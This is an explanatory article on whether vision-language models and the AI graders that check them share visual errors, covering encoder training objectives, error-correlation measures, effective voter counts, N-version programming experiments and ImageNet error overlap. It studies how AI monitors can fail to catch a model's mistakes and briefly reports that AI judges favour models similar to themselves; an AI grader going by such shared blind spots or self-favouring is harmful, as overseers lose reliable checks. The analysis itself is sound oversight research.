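# Whether mixing vision encoders and model families makes visual errors independent

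## What do vision encoders do, and why could a model and its grader share a mistake?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input. Developers often use a second VLM, called a grader, to judge whether the first one's statements about an image are right. For example, a user might show a VLM a photograph of a dog facing right and ask, "Is the dog facing left or right?" The VLM might answer "left", and the grader, given the photograph and the answer, might mark it correct. People find this question easy. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) includes it in a set of 300 similar questions, and human participants answered 95.7% of the set correctly on average.

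Two systems can make the same mistake by chance, especially when only two answers are possible. The greater worry is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes supposedly separate systems fail together, as when a power cut stops both a pump and its backup. Suppose a grader misreads one picture in ten. If its errors are independent of the model's, it will pass about a tenth of the model's misreadings. If both work from the same faulty description of the picture, it may pass nearly all of them. Builders can combine networks that learned to process images in different ways, or use a grader from a different developer. How much either helps depends on which parts the two systems share.

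### From picture to answer

Most open VLMs consist of a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes these parts in three well-known models. The vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe it. The encoder is usually a Vision Transformer, and *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes how this kind of network works. It cuts the image into a grid of square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches. A linear layer converts each patch's pixel values into a vector. Further layers then update each vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch showing brown fur comes to carry information about the dog around it. The last layer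 outputs one feature vector per patch and, in many designs, one more that summarises the whole image.

The adapter is a small network that converts these features into a form the language model can use. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, it merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring features into one "visual token", a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model processes the visual tokens together with the words of the question and produces the answer piece by piece. Some models, such as Llama 3.2, bring in the image features through separate attention layers instead of placing them in the prompt.

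In all these designs, the language model never receives the pixels. If the encoder gives a left-facing and a right-facing dog nearly the same vectors, the language model can't tell them apart, but it will still produce a fluent answer. The encoder may also lose information in its late layers. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, took features from every layer of several encoders and trained a small classifier to tell a rotated object from its mirror image. Information about pose was strongest in the middle layers and often gone by the last. A VLM that uses only the last layer could therefore miss an orientation that its encoder had represented in the middle layers. Qwen3-VL uses features from three depths of its encoder, which might preserve some of that information.

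The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder. It passes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication and feeds the result to the language model, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the encoding still happens in the early-to-middle layers of the language model, which behave like an implicit vision encoder.

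### What each training objective rewards

Which details survive in the features depends largely on the task that the encoder's developers set it in training. For CLIP, the model that popularised the use of captions, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs (32,768 in their runs). An image encoder turns each picture into a vector x and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector y. Both have length one, so their dot product measures how similar they are. Each picture's similarities to all N captions then become probabilities through a softmax, a function that makes a set of scores positive and scales them to sum to one. Training raises the probability of the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from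 each caption to all the pictures:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here t is a learned number that sets how sharply the softmax separates good matches from poor ones.

This loss trains the encoder to keep whatever distinguishes a picture's own caption from the 32,767 others in the batch. With a caption such as "our corgi on the beach", the breed and the beach account for nearly all of that difference. Encoding the direction the dog faces helps only if the caption mentions it and a rival caption in the same batch differs in little else. Still, CLIP's training does not teach the encoder to discard direction. Radford and colleagues altered their training images only with a random square crop, which does not swap left and right. Mason and colleagues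 also point out that captions sometimes describe orientation or viewpoint, so preserving that information can help the encoder match images to captions.

SigLIP, from Google, changes the form of the contest. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every combination of picture and caption in the batch as a separate yes-or-no decision on whether the two belong together:

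$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The label z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The learned offset b starts at −10 because false pairs vastly outnumber true ones and would otherwise dominate the first steps of training. SigLIP's loss uses less memory than CLIP's and gives better results with batches below about 16,000 pairs; above that size, the results are similar. The choice of loss matters much less for shared error. CLIP and SigLIP are both CLIP-type encoders, meaning encoders trained to match images with their captions, so training pushes them to ignore the same things.

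Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone, without captions or labels. The DINO line, from Meta, does this by self-distillation: a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network that is itself a running average of the student's past weights. In the original version, Caron and colleagues cut from each image two large views, each covering more than about half of it, and several small ones. They also altered the views by shifting colours, blurring or inverting bright tones. The teacher processes only the large views and the student processes all of them. With V for the full set of views of one image, and P for the probability distribution that each network puts out, the student minimises

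$$\sum_{x\in\{x_1^{g},\,x_2^{g}\}}\ \sum_{x'\in V,\;x'\neq x} H\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,P_{\text{student}}(x')\big)$$

where the two x's marked g are the large views and H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output, centring and sharpening, stop both networks from settling on the same output for every picture.

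DINO training therefore rewards an encoder for keeping what two views of one scene share and discarding what the alterations change. Mason and colleagues list horizontal flips among the alterations used to train the later versions, DINOv2 and DINOv3. A flipped view of a right-facing dog shows a left-facing dog, and the student must still match the teacher, so this part of the objective discourages the encoder from distinguishing left from right more directly than CLIP's objective does. Other terms have the opposite effect because they reward local detail. In a task that DINOv2 adds, described in *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), the student sees an image with some patches masked and must produce the teacher's features at the masked positions. The two aims compete. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that accuracy at naming the object in an image rose throughout training,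 while accuracy at outlining objects fell after about 200,000 steps. Their fix, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between patches of an image close to those that an earlier copy of the network produced.

Training objectives are an uncertain guide to what an encoder's features contain. In Mason and colleagues' hardest test, which used block figures rotated freely in three dimensions, only the largest DINOv3 model showed any ability to distinguish rotated shapes from mirrored ones, regardless of whether training included flips.

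The two types of encoder are also less distinct than they were. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds a captioning task to SigLIP's loss and, for the last 20% of training, self-distillation and masked prediction in the style of DINO. A builder who pairs SigLIP 2 with DINOv2 is therefore mixing encoders whose training partly overlaps.

### Fusing, voting and grading

There are three ways to combine different encoders or models. Feature fusion gives one language model the combined features from two or more encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv2. This may well reduce the number of dogs the model gets wrong, since one encoder can supply information the other dropped. But the system still gives a single answer, so when that answer is wrong, there is no second answer to compare it with. In voting, separate models answer the same question and the builder takes the majority answer.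 In grading, one model answers and another judges the answer.

Only voting and grading produce a second answer that can differ from the first, and a builder can use that difference as a signal to try again or ask a person. A voter receives only the picture and the question, while a grader also receives the first model's answer and may be biased towards it. Fusion can even make a second opinion less useful, because if every developer fused the same two encoders, each model might improve while all of them became more alike.

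### Where a common cause can enter

A model and its grader can share a mistake most directly by sharing an encoder's weights. Two VLMs built on the same encoder start from the same features, so both lack whatever those features leave out. *Eyes Wide Shut?* offers some evidence that VLMs inherit their encoder's weaknesses. It sorts its questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting, and compares CLIP's score on each pattern with the scores of VLMs. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder, the correlation exceeded 0.7. Nine patterns make a small sample, and the questions came from images chosen because CLIP confuses them, so the correlation doesn't show how much of everyday error is inherited.

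Encoders with different weights can still be trained on similar images. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, for example, and any encoder trained on photographs can pick up that bias. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers 25 encoders with training tasks that range from naming objects to matching captions to self-distillation. In all of them, a simple classifier could identify which patches belong to the foreground object, and most relied on similar cues, treating regions that are enclosed or bulge outwards as the object. Those cues are usually right, but on a picture where they mislead, encoders trained on quite different tasks could make the same mistake. Developers also draw on overlapping image collections, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

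Models can also come to share mistakes in a third way, through captions and tuning data produced by other models. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to rewrite the captions of web images, and later trained Qwen3-VL to imitate stronger teacher models. If the earlier model tends to write "facing left" for a dog that faces right, Qwen3-VL is trained on that caption as if it were correct. Any other model trained on captions from the same source is exposed to the same mistake, whichever vision encoder it uses.

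When the encoder's features don't settle a question, the language model has to fill the gap with what is usual in text, and two copies of the same language model will tend to fill it the same way. Models with different brand names can contain the same language model. InternVL3.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, pairs its own encoder with several of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, according to the table of pairings in *InternVL3.5* (2025). It matches Qwen3-VL closely enough that *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) uses the two families as a near-controlled comparison, in which the language model stays fixed and mainly the encoder varies.

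Finally, the picture itself may be hard, for example because the dog is tiny, blurred or half behind a fence. Even systems with nothing in common will fail together on such images more often than their average accuracies suggest, as people do. Changing the encoder or developer doesn't remove these shared errors.

### Which encoders current open models use

CLIP-type encoders are the most common in recent open-weight families, whose developers publish the trained weights. Google's Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, and its developers kept that encoder frozen while they trained the language model (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). InternViT, the encoder in InternVL3.5, began with the same kind of image-text matching, and its developers then refined it together with a language model by next-word prediction (*Intern-S1*, 2025). The developers of the later Intern-S1-Pro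 again trained an encoder by contrastive learning, using about 300 million image-text pairs from public caption collections (*Intern-S1-Pro*, 2026).

Developers choose language-aligned encoders partly for convenience. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares Perception Encoder, a CLIP-type encoder from Meta, with a DINOv3 encoder of equal size. DINOv3 did very well on purely visual tasks but learned slowly once attached to a language model, and the report concludes that an encoder needs prior alignment with language for efficient training. Rankings encourage the same choice. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks versions of SigLIP 2 fourth, fifth, tenth and eleventh.

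| Model family | Vision encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP, 400 million parameters, frozen | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| Gemma 4 | Vision Transformer, 150 or 550 million parameters, frozen; none in the 12B model | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters (300 million in the 2B and 4B models), trained further | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
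| InternVL3.5 | InternViT, 300 million or about 5.5 billion parameters | *InternVL3.5* |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Vision Transformer trained on image-caption pairs | *Intern-S1-Pro* |
| STEP3-VL-10B | Perception Encoder | *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* |

*Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that Alibaba's later Qwen3.5 keeps a visual front end similar to Qwen3-VL's but no longer passes on features from several depths of the encoder.

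A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to what two models share. If Gemma 3 grades Qwen3-VL, the language models differ, but the encoders belong to the same family, since Google trained both SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on WebLI, its collection of web images. If InternVL3.5-8B grades Qwen3-VL-8B, the encoders differ, but both models are built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B.

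## How is shared error measured, and what is a second opinion worth?

How many of a model's mistakes its grader will miss depends on how often the two make errors on the same pictures, which their separate error rates don't show. Researchers measure that overlap in several ways, and some measures make two systems look far more independent than they are.

### From error correlation to missed errors

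Take a set of images with known answers, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that two systems get wrong. For each image, let e₁ be 1 if the first system is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define e₂ in the same way for the second. The product e₁e₂ equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average over all images is P(both wrong). The covariance of e₁ and e₂ is that average minus the product of their separate averages, or P(both wrong) − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives the correlation coefficient, which statisticians write as φ (phi) when both quantities are 0 or 1. Rearranging the definition gives

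$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the rate at which independent systems would fail together, and the second is the excess. Dividing both sides by p₁ gives the conditional miss rate, the chance that the second system is wrong on an image given that the first is wrong. If both systems have the same error rate p, this rate is p + φ(1 − p). The table shows this rate for two systems that each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

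| φ | Both wrong | Conditional miss rate | Both give the same answer | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% | 92.8% | 6.9% |

A builder who accepts an answer only when both systems give it cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to 1.2% if the systems' errors are independent, but only to 6.9% if φ is 0.6. When the systems have equal error rates, each is wrong in half of the disagreements, so a disagreement tells the builder that a picture needs a closer look but not which answer to keep.

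The highest value φ can reach depends on the error rates. Suppose one system gets 10% of images wrong and a second gets 2% wrong, all of them images the first also gets wrong. The overlap is as large as it can be, but φ is only 0.43, and the conditional miss rate is 20%. Two systems with 10% error each and the same φ would have a conditional miss rate of 49%. φ is therefore a poor guide to missed errors unless the error rates are reported with it. Wrong labels also inflate φ. If 2% of the labels are wrong, two perfect systems will both seem to fail on those images, and φ will be 1.

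Estimating shared error precisely takes many errors. If the first system gets 100 images wrong and the second misses 37 of them, the 95% margin on that 37% is about ten points either way. With only ten errors, it would be about thirty points. To show with 99% confidence that two systems fail together on fewer than one image in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,600 images with no joint failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) apply this calculation to nuclear safety software in *Modelling software design diversity*. For life-critical software, where the tolerable failure rates are far lower, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence.

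### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of similarity is how often two models agree, but it is not very sensitive to shared error. In the table, agreement rises only from 82% to 93% while the conditional miss rate rises from 10% to 64%. The range of agreement rates narrows further as models improve. Two independent models with 99% accuracy agree on 98% of yes-or-no questions because both are nearly always right.

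Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out the formula. It has the form of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each model is right or wrong:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

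Here c_obs is the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂. In the middle row of the table, k is (0.874 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.3, the same as φ. The two are equal when the models have equal error rates; otherwise, k is closer to zero. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers φ because kappa combines how common errors are with how strongly they are correlated. That criticism is fair, but it also partly applies to φ, as the example with error rates of 10% and 2% shows.

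Neither measure distinguishes one wrong answer from another. If a picture shows three dogs and one model answers "two" while the other answers "four", both measures count a shared failure, although a builder who compared the answers would see at once that something was wrong. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, which they used to show that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. It works on multiple-choice questions and uses the probability q(o) that each model gives to each option o. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over the question set D:

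$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{o\in O(x)}q_1(o)\,q_2(o)$$

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar q_1\bar q_2+(1-\bar q_1)(1-\bar q_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}$$

O(x) is the set of options for question x, and each q̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. The expected agreement is the agreement between independent models that spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two fully confident models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and both fail on 6.4%. Their error consistency is 0.6 regardless of which wrong options they choose. Their CAPA is 0.61 if they always choose the same wrong option when both fail, and 0.27 if they never do.

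CAPA assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, which is a strong assumption. When almost every model picks the same wrong option, CAPA will report similarity between models that have little else in common. It can also understate similarity. Two identical copies of a model that gives its preferred answer only 51% probability on each of a set of yes-or-no questions score close to 0, as if they were independent. That score is reasonable if the copies sample their answers at random from those probabilities, but copies that always give the more likely answer will make exactly the same errors.

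### The effective number of voters

A builder with three or more models can take a majority vote. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. If three models each have a 10% error rate and err independently, their majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If they always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single model.

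The effective number of voters expresses how far a panel falls short of Condorcet's condition. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish and starts from averaging. Rescale each model's errors to have a variance of one. The average of n independent models then has a variance of 1/n, but if every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The number of independent models that would give the same variance is

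$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.3, nine models count as 2.6 independent voters, and a panel of any size counts as at most 1/ρ = 3.3. Kohli applied the formula to nine text models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning. The mean φ was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

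A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked e-commerce labels counted as about 2.6 voters, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel gained almost nothing from voting, since it was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Kish's formula doesn't include the models' accuracy. It also describes an average of rescaled errors, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, rather than a majority vote. Because it uses only the mean correlation, it can't show whether a panel contains, for example, five near-copies of one model.

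Measures based on eigenvalues use the whole pattern of correlations. Arrange the correlations between all pairs of models in an n by n matrix, with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues λ sum to n, and each gives the amount of variation along one pattern of error. If the models are independent, all n eigenvalues are equal. If they all fail together, a single eigenvalue takes the whole sum. The participation ratio turns this into a count:

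$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

When every pair has the same correlation ρ, the participation ratio is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ²). This is Kish's formula with ρ squared, so it gives a larger number for the same panel. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 between every pair have a participation ratio of about 4, against a Kish number of 2.2. Kohli instead divided n by the largest eigenvalue and obtained 2.16. That measure equals Kish's number when all the correlations are equal. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports a participation ratio of 2.86 for 17 VLMs, but the largest eigenvalue accounts for 58% of the total, so Kohli's measure would give only 1.7.

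The participation ratio also discards the sign of the correlations, because it squares them. Two models that each have a 10% error rate and never fail together have a φ of −0.11, which makes a second opinion more useful than it would be if their errors were independent. Kish's formula gives 2.25 effective voters for this pair, while the participation ratio gives 1.98.

### Why models built independently still fail together

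These numbers don't explain why failures coincide. Software engineers studied this question in the 1980s because aircraft and reactors can run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and compare the outputs. The technique, N-version programming, relies on the versions failing on different inputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what would happen if the teams did work independently.

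They treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that such teams might write. The chance that a program drawn this way fails on input x is θ(x), which later authors call the difficulty of x. For VLMs, the input would be an image with a question, and the draw would be from all the models that a given way of training might produce. On any single image, two independently drawn models fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over images gives

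$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=\left(E[\theta]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

Here E is the average over images and Var is the variance. If errors were truly independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every image is equally hard, so in practice models built independently will fail together more often than systems with independent errors would.

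Differences in image difficulty can strongly correlate two models' errors even when neither model influences the other. Suppose 10% of images are hard, with a failure chance of 0.82, and the other 90% are easy, with a failure chance of 0.02. Each model is then wrong on 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 10% of images. If the models fail independently at each difficulty level, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.76%, so the conditional miss rate is about 68% and φ is 0.64. A failure by the first model raises the chance that the image is hard from 10% to 82%, which makes the second model more likely to fail too.

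Voting hardly helps in this example. A majority of three models would be wrong 9.3% of the time and a majority of five 9.6%, and the error rate rises back towards 10% as the panel grows. Most models get the hard images wrong, so the majority of a larger panel is more likely to get them wrong too. Eckhardt and Lee describe a similar case in which seven versions did better than any other number.

Difficulty depends on the method as well as on the image. Littlewood and colleagues note that a different way of developing software would give different values of θ. For instance, the direction a dog faces is easy for people to identify but hard for any model whose training discards orientation. There is some evidence from text that what is difficult for models differs from what is difficult for people. Each of Kohli's items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli measured difficulty by how much they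 disagreed. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explained little of the overlap, though sorting the items into only three levels may have hidden some of its effect.

### The case for deliberately different methods

If the method helps to decide which images are hard, a second method may have different hard images. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

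$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, it can be negative. Two methods could in principle fail together even less often than independent systems.

Suppose method A uses a CLIP-type encoder and method B a self-supervised one. Each still finds 10% of images hard, and fails with probability 0.82 on those and 0.02 on the rest, but only half of each method's hard images are also hard for the other. Then 5% of images are hard for both methods, 5% only for A, 5% only for B, and 85% for neither. Both methods fail on 0.05 × 0.82² + 0.10 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.02² = 3.56% of images. The conditional miss rate falls from 68% to 36%, although neither method has become more accurate.

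| Share of A's hard images that are also hard for B | Both wrong | Conditional miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.8% | 68% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 3.6% | 36% | 0.28 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 10% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.4% | 4% | −0.07 |

In theory, deliberate diversity helps because removing each ten points of overlap lowers the conditional miss rate by 6.4 points. A second encoder can therefore be worth having even if it shares many of the first one's hard images. The overlap between real encoders has to be measured.

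A grader needs to be accurate as well as different from the model. A grader with fully independent errors that misread 40% of images would miss 40% of the model's errors, slightly more than the grader that shares half the model's hard images but has only 10% error. It would also raise many more false alarms. At equal accuracy, different methods are guaranteed to beat repeated use of one only where one correct system is enough. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a reactor with two protection channels, either of which can order a shutdown. A grader works the same way if its objection always sends the picture to a person. The guarantee does not extend to a majority vote of three, and Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which mixing methods makes the vote worse.

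The theory also describes averages over all the models a method might produce, so a particular pair can do much better or worse. Software engineers could seldom estimate θ, because that takes many versions of the same program. Researchers can now roughly estimate it by giving one set of questions to dozens of VLMs, although models that share encoders and data are hardly independent samples.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

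John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program.

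Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, so the researchers rejected independence.

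About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the vertex in the middle. All the common faults in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers didn't prevent them. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

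Supporters of N-version programming objected, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of its inventors, and several former students. Knight and Leveson quote their main criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA study of six programs. The programmers in that study removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

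Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, which was lower than the rates UCLA had reported for its own experiments, where it reported any. They also objected to counting identical faults, because in their data quite different faults had often caused programs to fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether failures were independent. The evidence favours them on independence, although theirs is one side of a bitter argument. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs developed by a process similar to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

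The experiment is weaker evidence against voting itself. Knight and Leveson report that single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million and majorities of three on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the majorities would have failed on fewer than two. Voting still removed most failures, and Knight and Leveson never concluded that it doesn't work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Five agent systems running 23 models received the original specification and were asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the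 smallest circle that contains them.

Switching to a different agent system reduced shared failures only modestly. Among pairs of programs from the same system in which both had failed at least once, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) for pairs from different systems. Majority voting among three programs still lowered the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131. These figures could easily differ on another task, since they come from one specification and a few bugs dominated the failures.

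*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Overall, majority voting among three programs added 43% as much reliability as it would have if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, it added less than 30% as much.

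## Do encoders trained in different ways misclassify different images?

Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts that a second method helps to the extent that the images that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for the first. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, which are easy to score because they name the main object in a picture. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools, with 50,000 images set aside for validation.

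### Early classifiers shared most of their mistakes

For years, changing a classifier's design had little effect on which images it misclassified. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models across all 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. At the models' mean accuracy of 75.6%, this agreement implies an error consistency of about 0.6 and a conditional miss rate of roughly 70%. A follow-up, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), measured how often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong. This happened less often as the stronger model's accuracy increased.

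In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) tested 16 convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, on line drawings, silhouettes and other altered images. The highest error consistency, 0.79, was between two networks with quite different architectures, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Geirhos and colleagues warned that combining such networks might help less than their builders hoped. The networks' errors were much less similar to people's. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, error consistency was 0.07 between people and a standard network, compared with 0.33 between one person and another.

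In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) traced much of this agreement to the images. They trained versions of one network with different optimisers, learning rates, architectures and samples of the data. Error consistency stayed around 0.7 whichever of these they changed, and a new architecture made no more difference than random variation in the hardware. They then compared eleven very different models, including CLIP and the self-supervised SimCLR. Nearly all the models classified 46.0% of the images correctly, and nearly all misclassified 11.5%. Without these two groups of images, error consistency fell, in many cases almost to zero.

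Eckhardt and Lee described this pattern, in which independently built systems fail together because some inputs are harder than others. But the last step probably exaggerates the pattern, because discarding images on which nearly all the models agree will lower the measured agreement between any two of them.

### A ladder of training differences

Most of these classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet labels. By 2021, CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model from Google, had reached comparable accuracy by training on web captions. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) included both models in a test of whether classifiers make more distinct errors when their training methods differ more.

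They collected 82 models and compared them with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained on ImageNet labels. They sorted the models by how much their training differed from the ResNet-50's. The smallest difference was in the random starting weights alone, followed by differences in hyperparameters (such as the learning rate), architecture, training framework (another objective on the same images), and finally dataset. The main comparison included only models with 74–78% accuracy, so that a change in overlap would not simply reflect a change in accuracy.

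Error inconsistency is the share of images on which exactly one of two models is right. For ResNet-50 and ALIGN, it was 23.0%. ResNet-50 was wrong on 23.5% of images and ALIGN on 24.5%, so both were wrong on (23.5 + 24.5 − 23.0)/2 = 12.5%. ALIGN therefore missed 53% of the images that ResNet-50 missed. The table gives this share for other models, calculated the same way. If errors were independent, the share would be about 24% for every model.

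| Difference from the ResNet-50 | Second model | Only one model right | Conditional miss rate | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 83% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | ResNet-50, learning rate 0.2 | 8.7% | 82% | 77.4% |
| Architecture | EfficientNet-B0 | 11.4% | 75% | 78.7% |
| Architecture | ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer | 14.7% | 73% | 78.9% |
| Framework | SimCLR | 12.8% | 75% | 78.4% |
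| Dataset | ViT-S/16, trained on more labelled images | 12.5% | 71% | 79.7% |
| Dataset and objective | CLIP-S with a trained classifier | 16.9% | 66% | 80.4% |
| Dataset and objective | CLIP-L, zero-shot | 21.4% | 54% | 83.2% |
| Dataset and objective | ALIGN, zero-shot | 23.0% | 53% | 83.4% |

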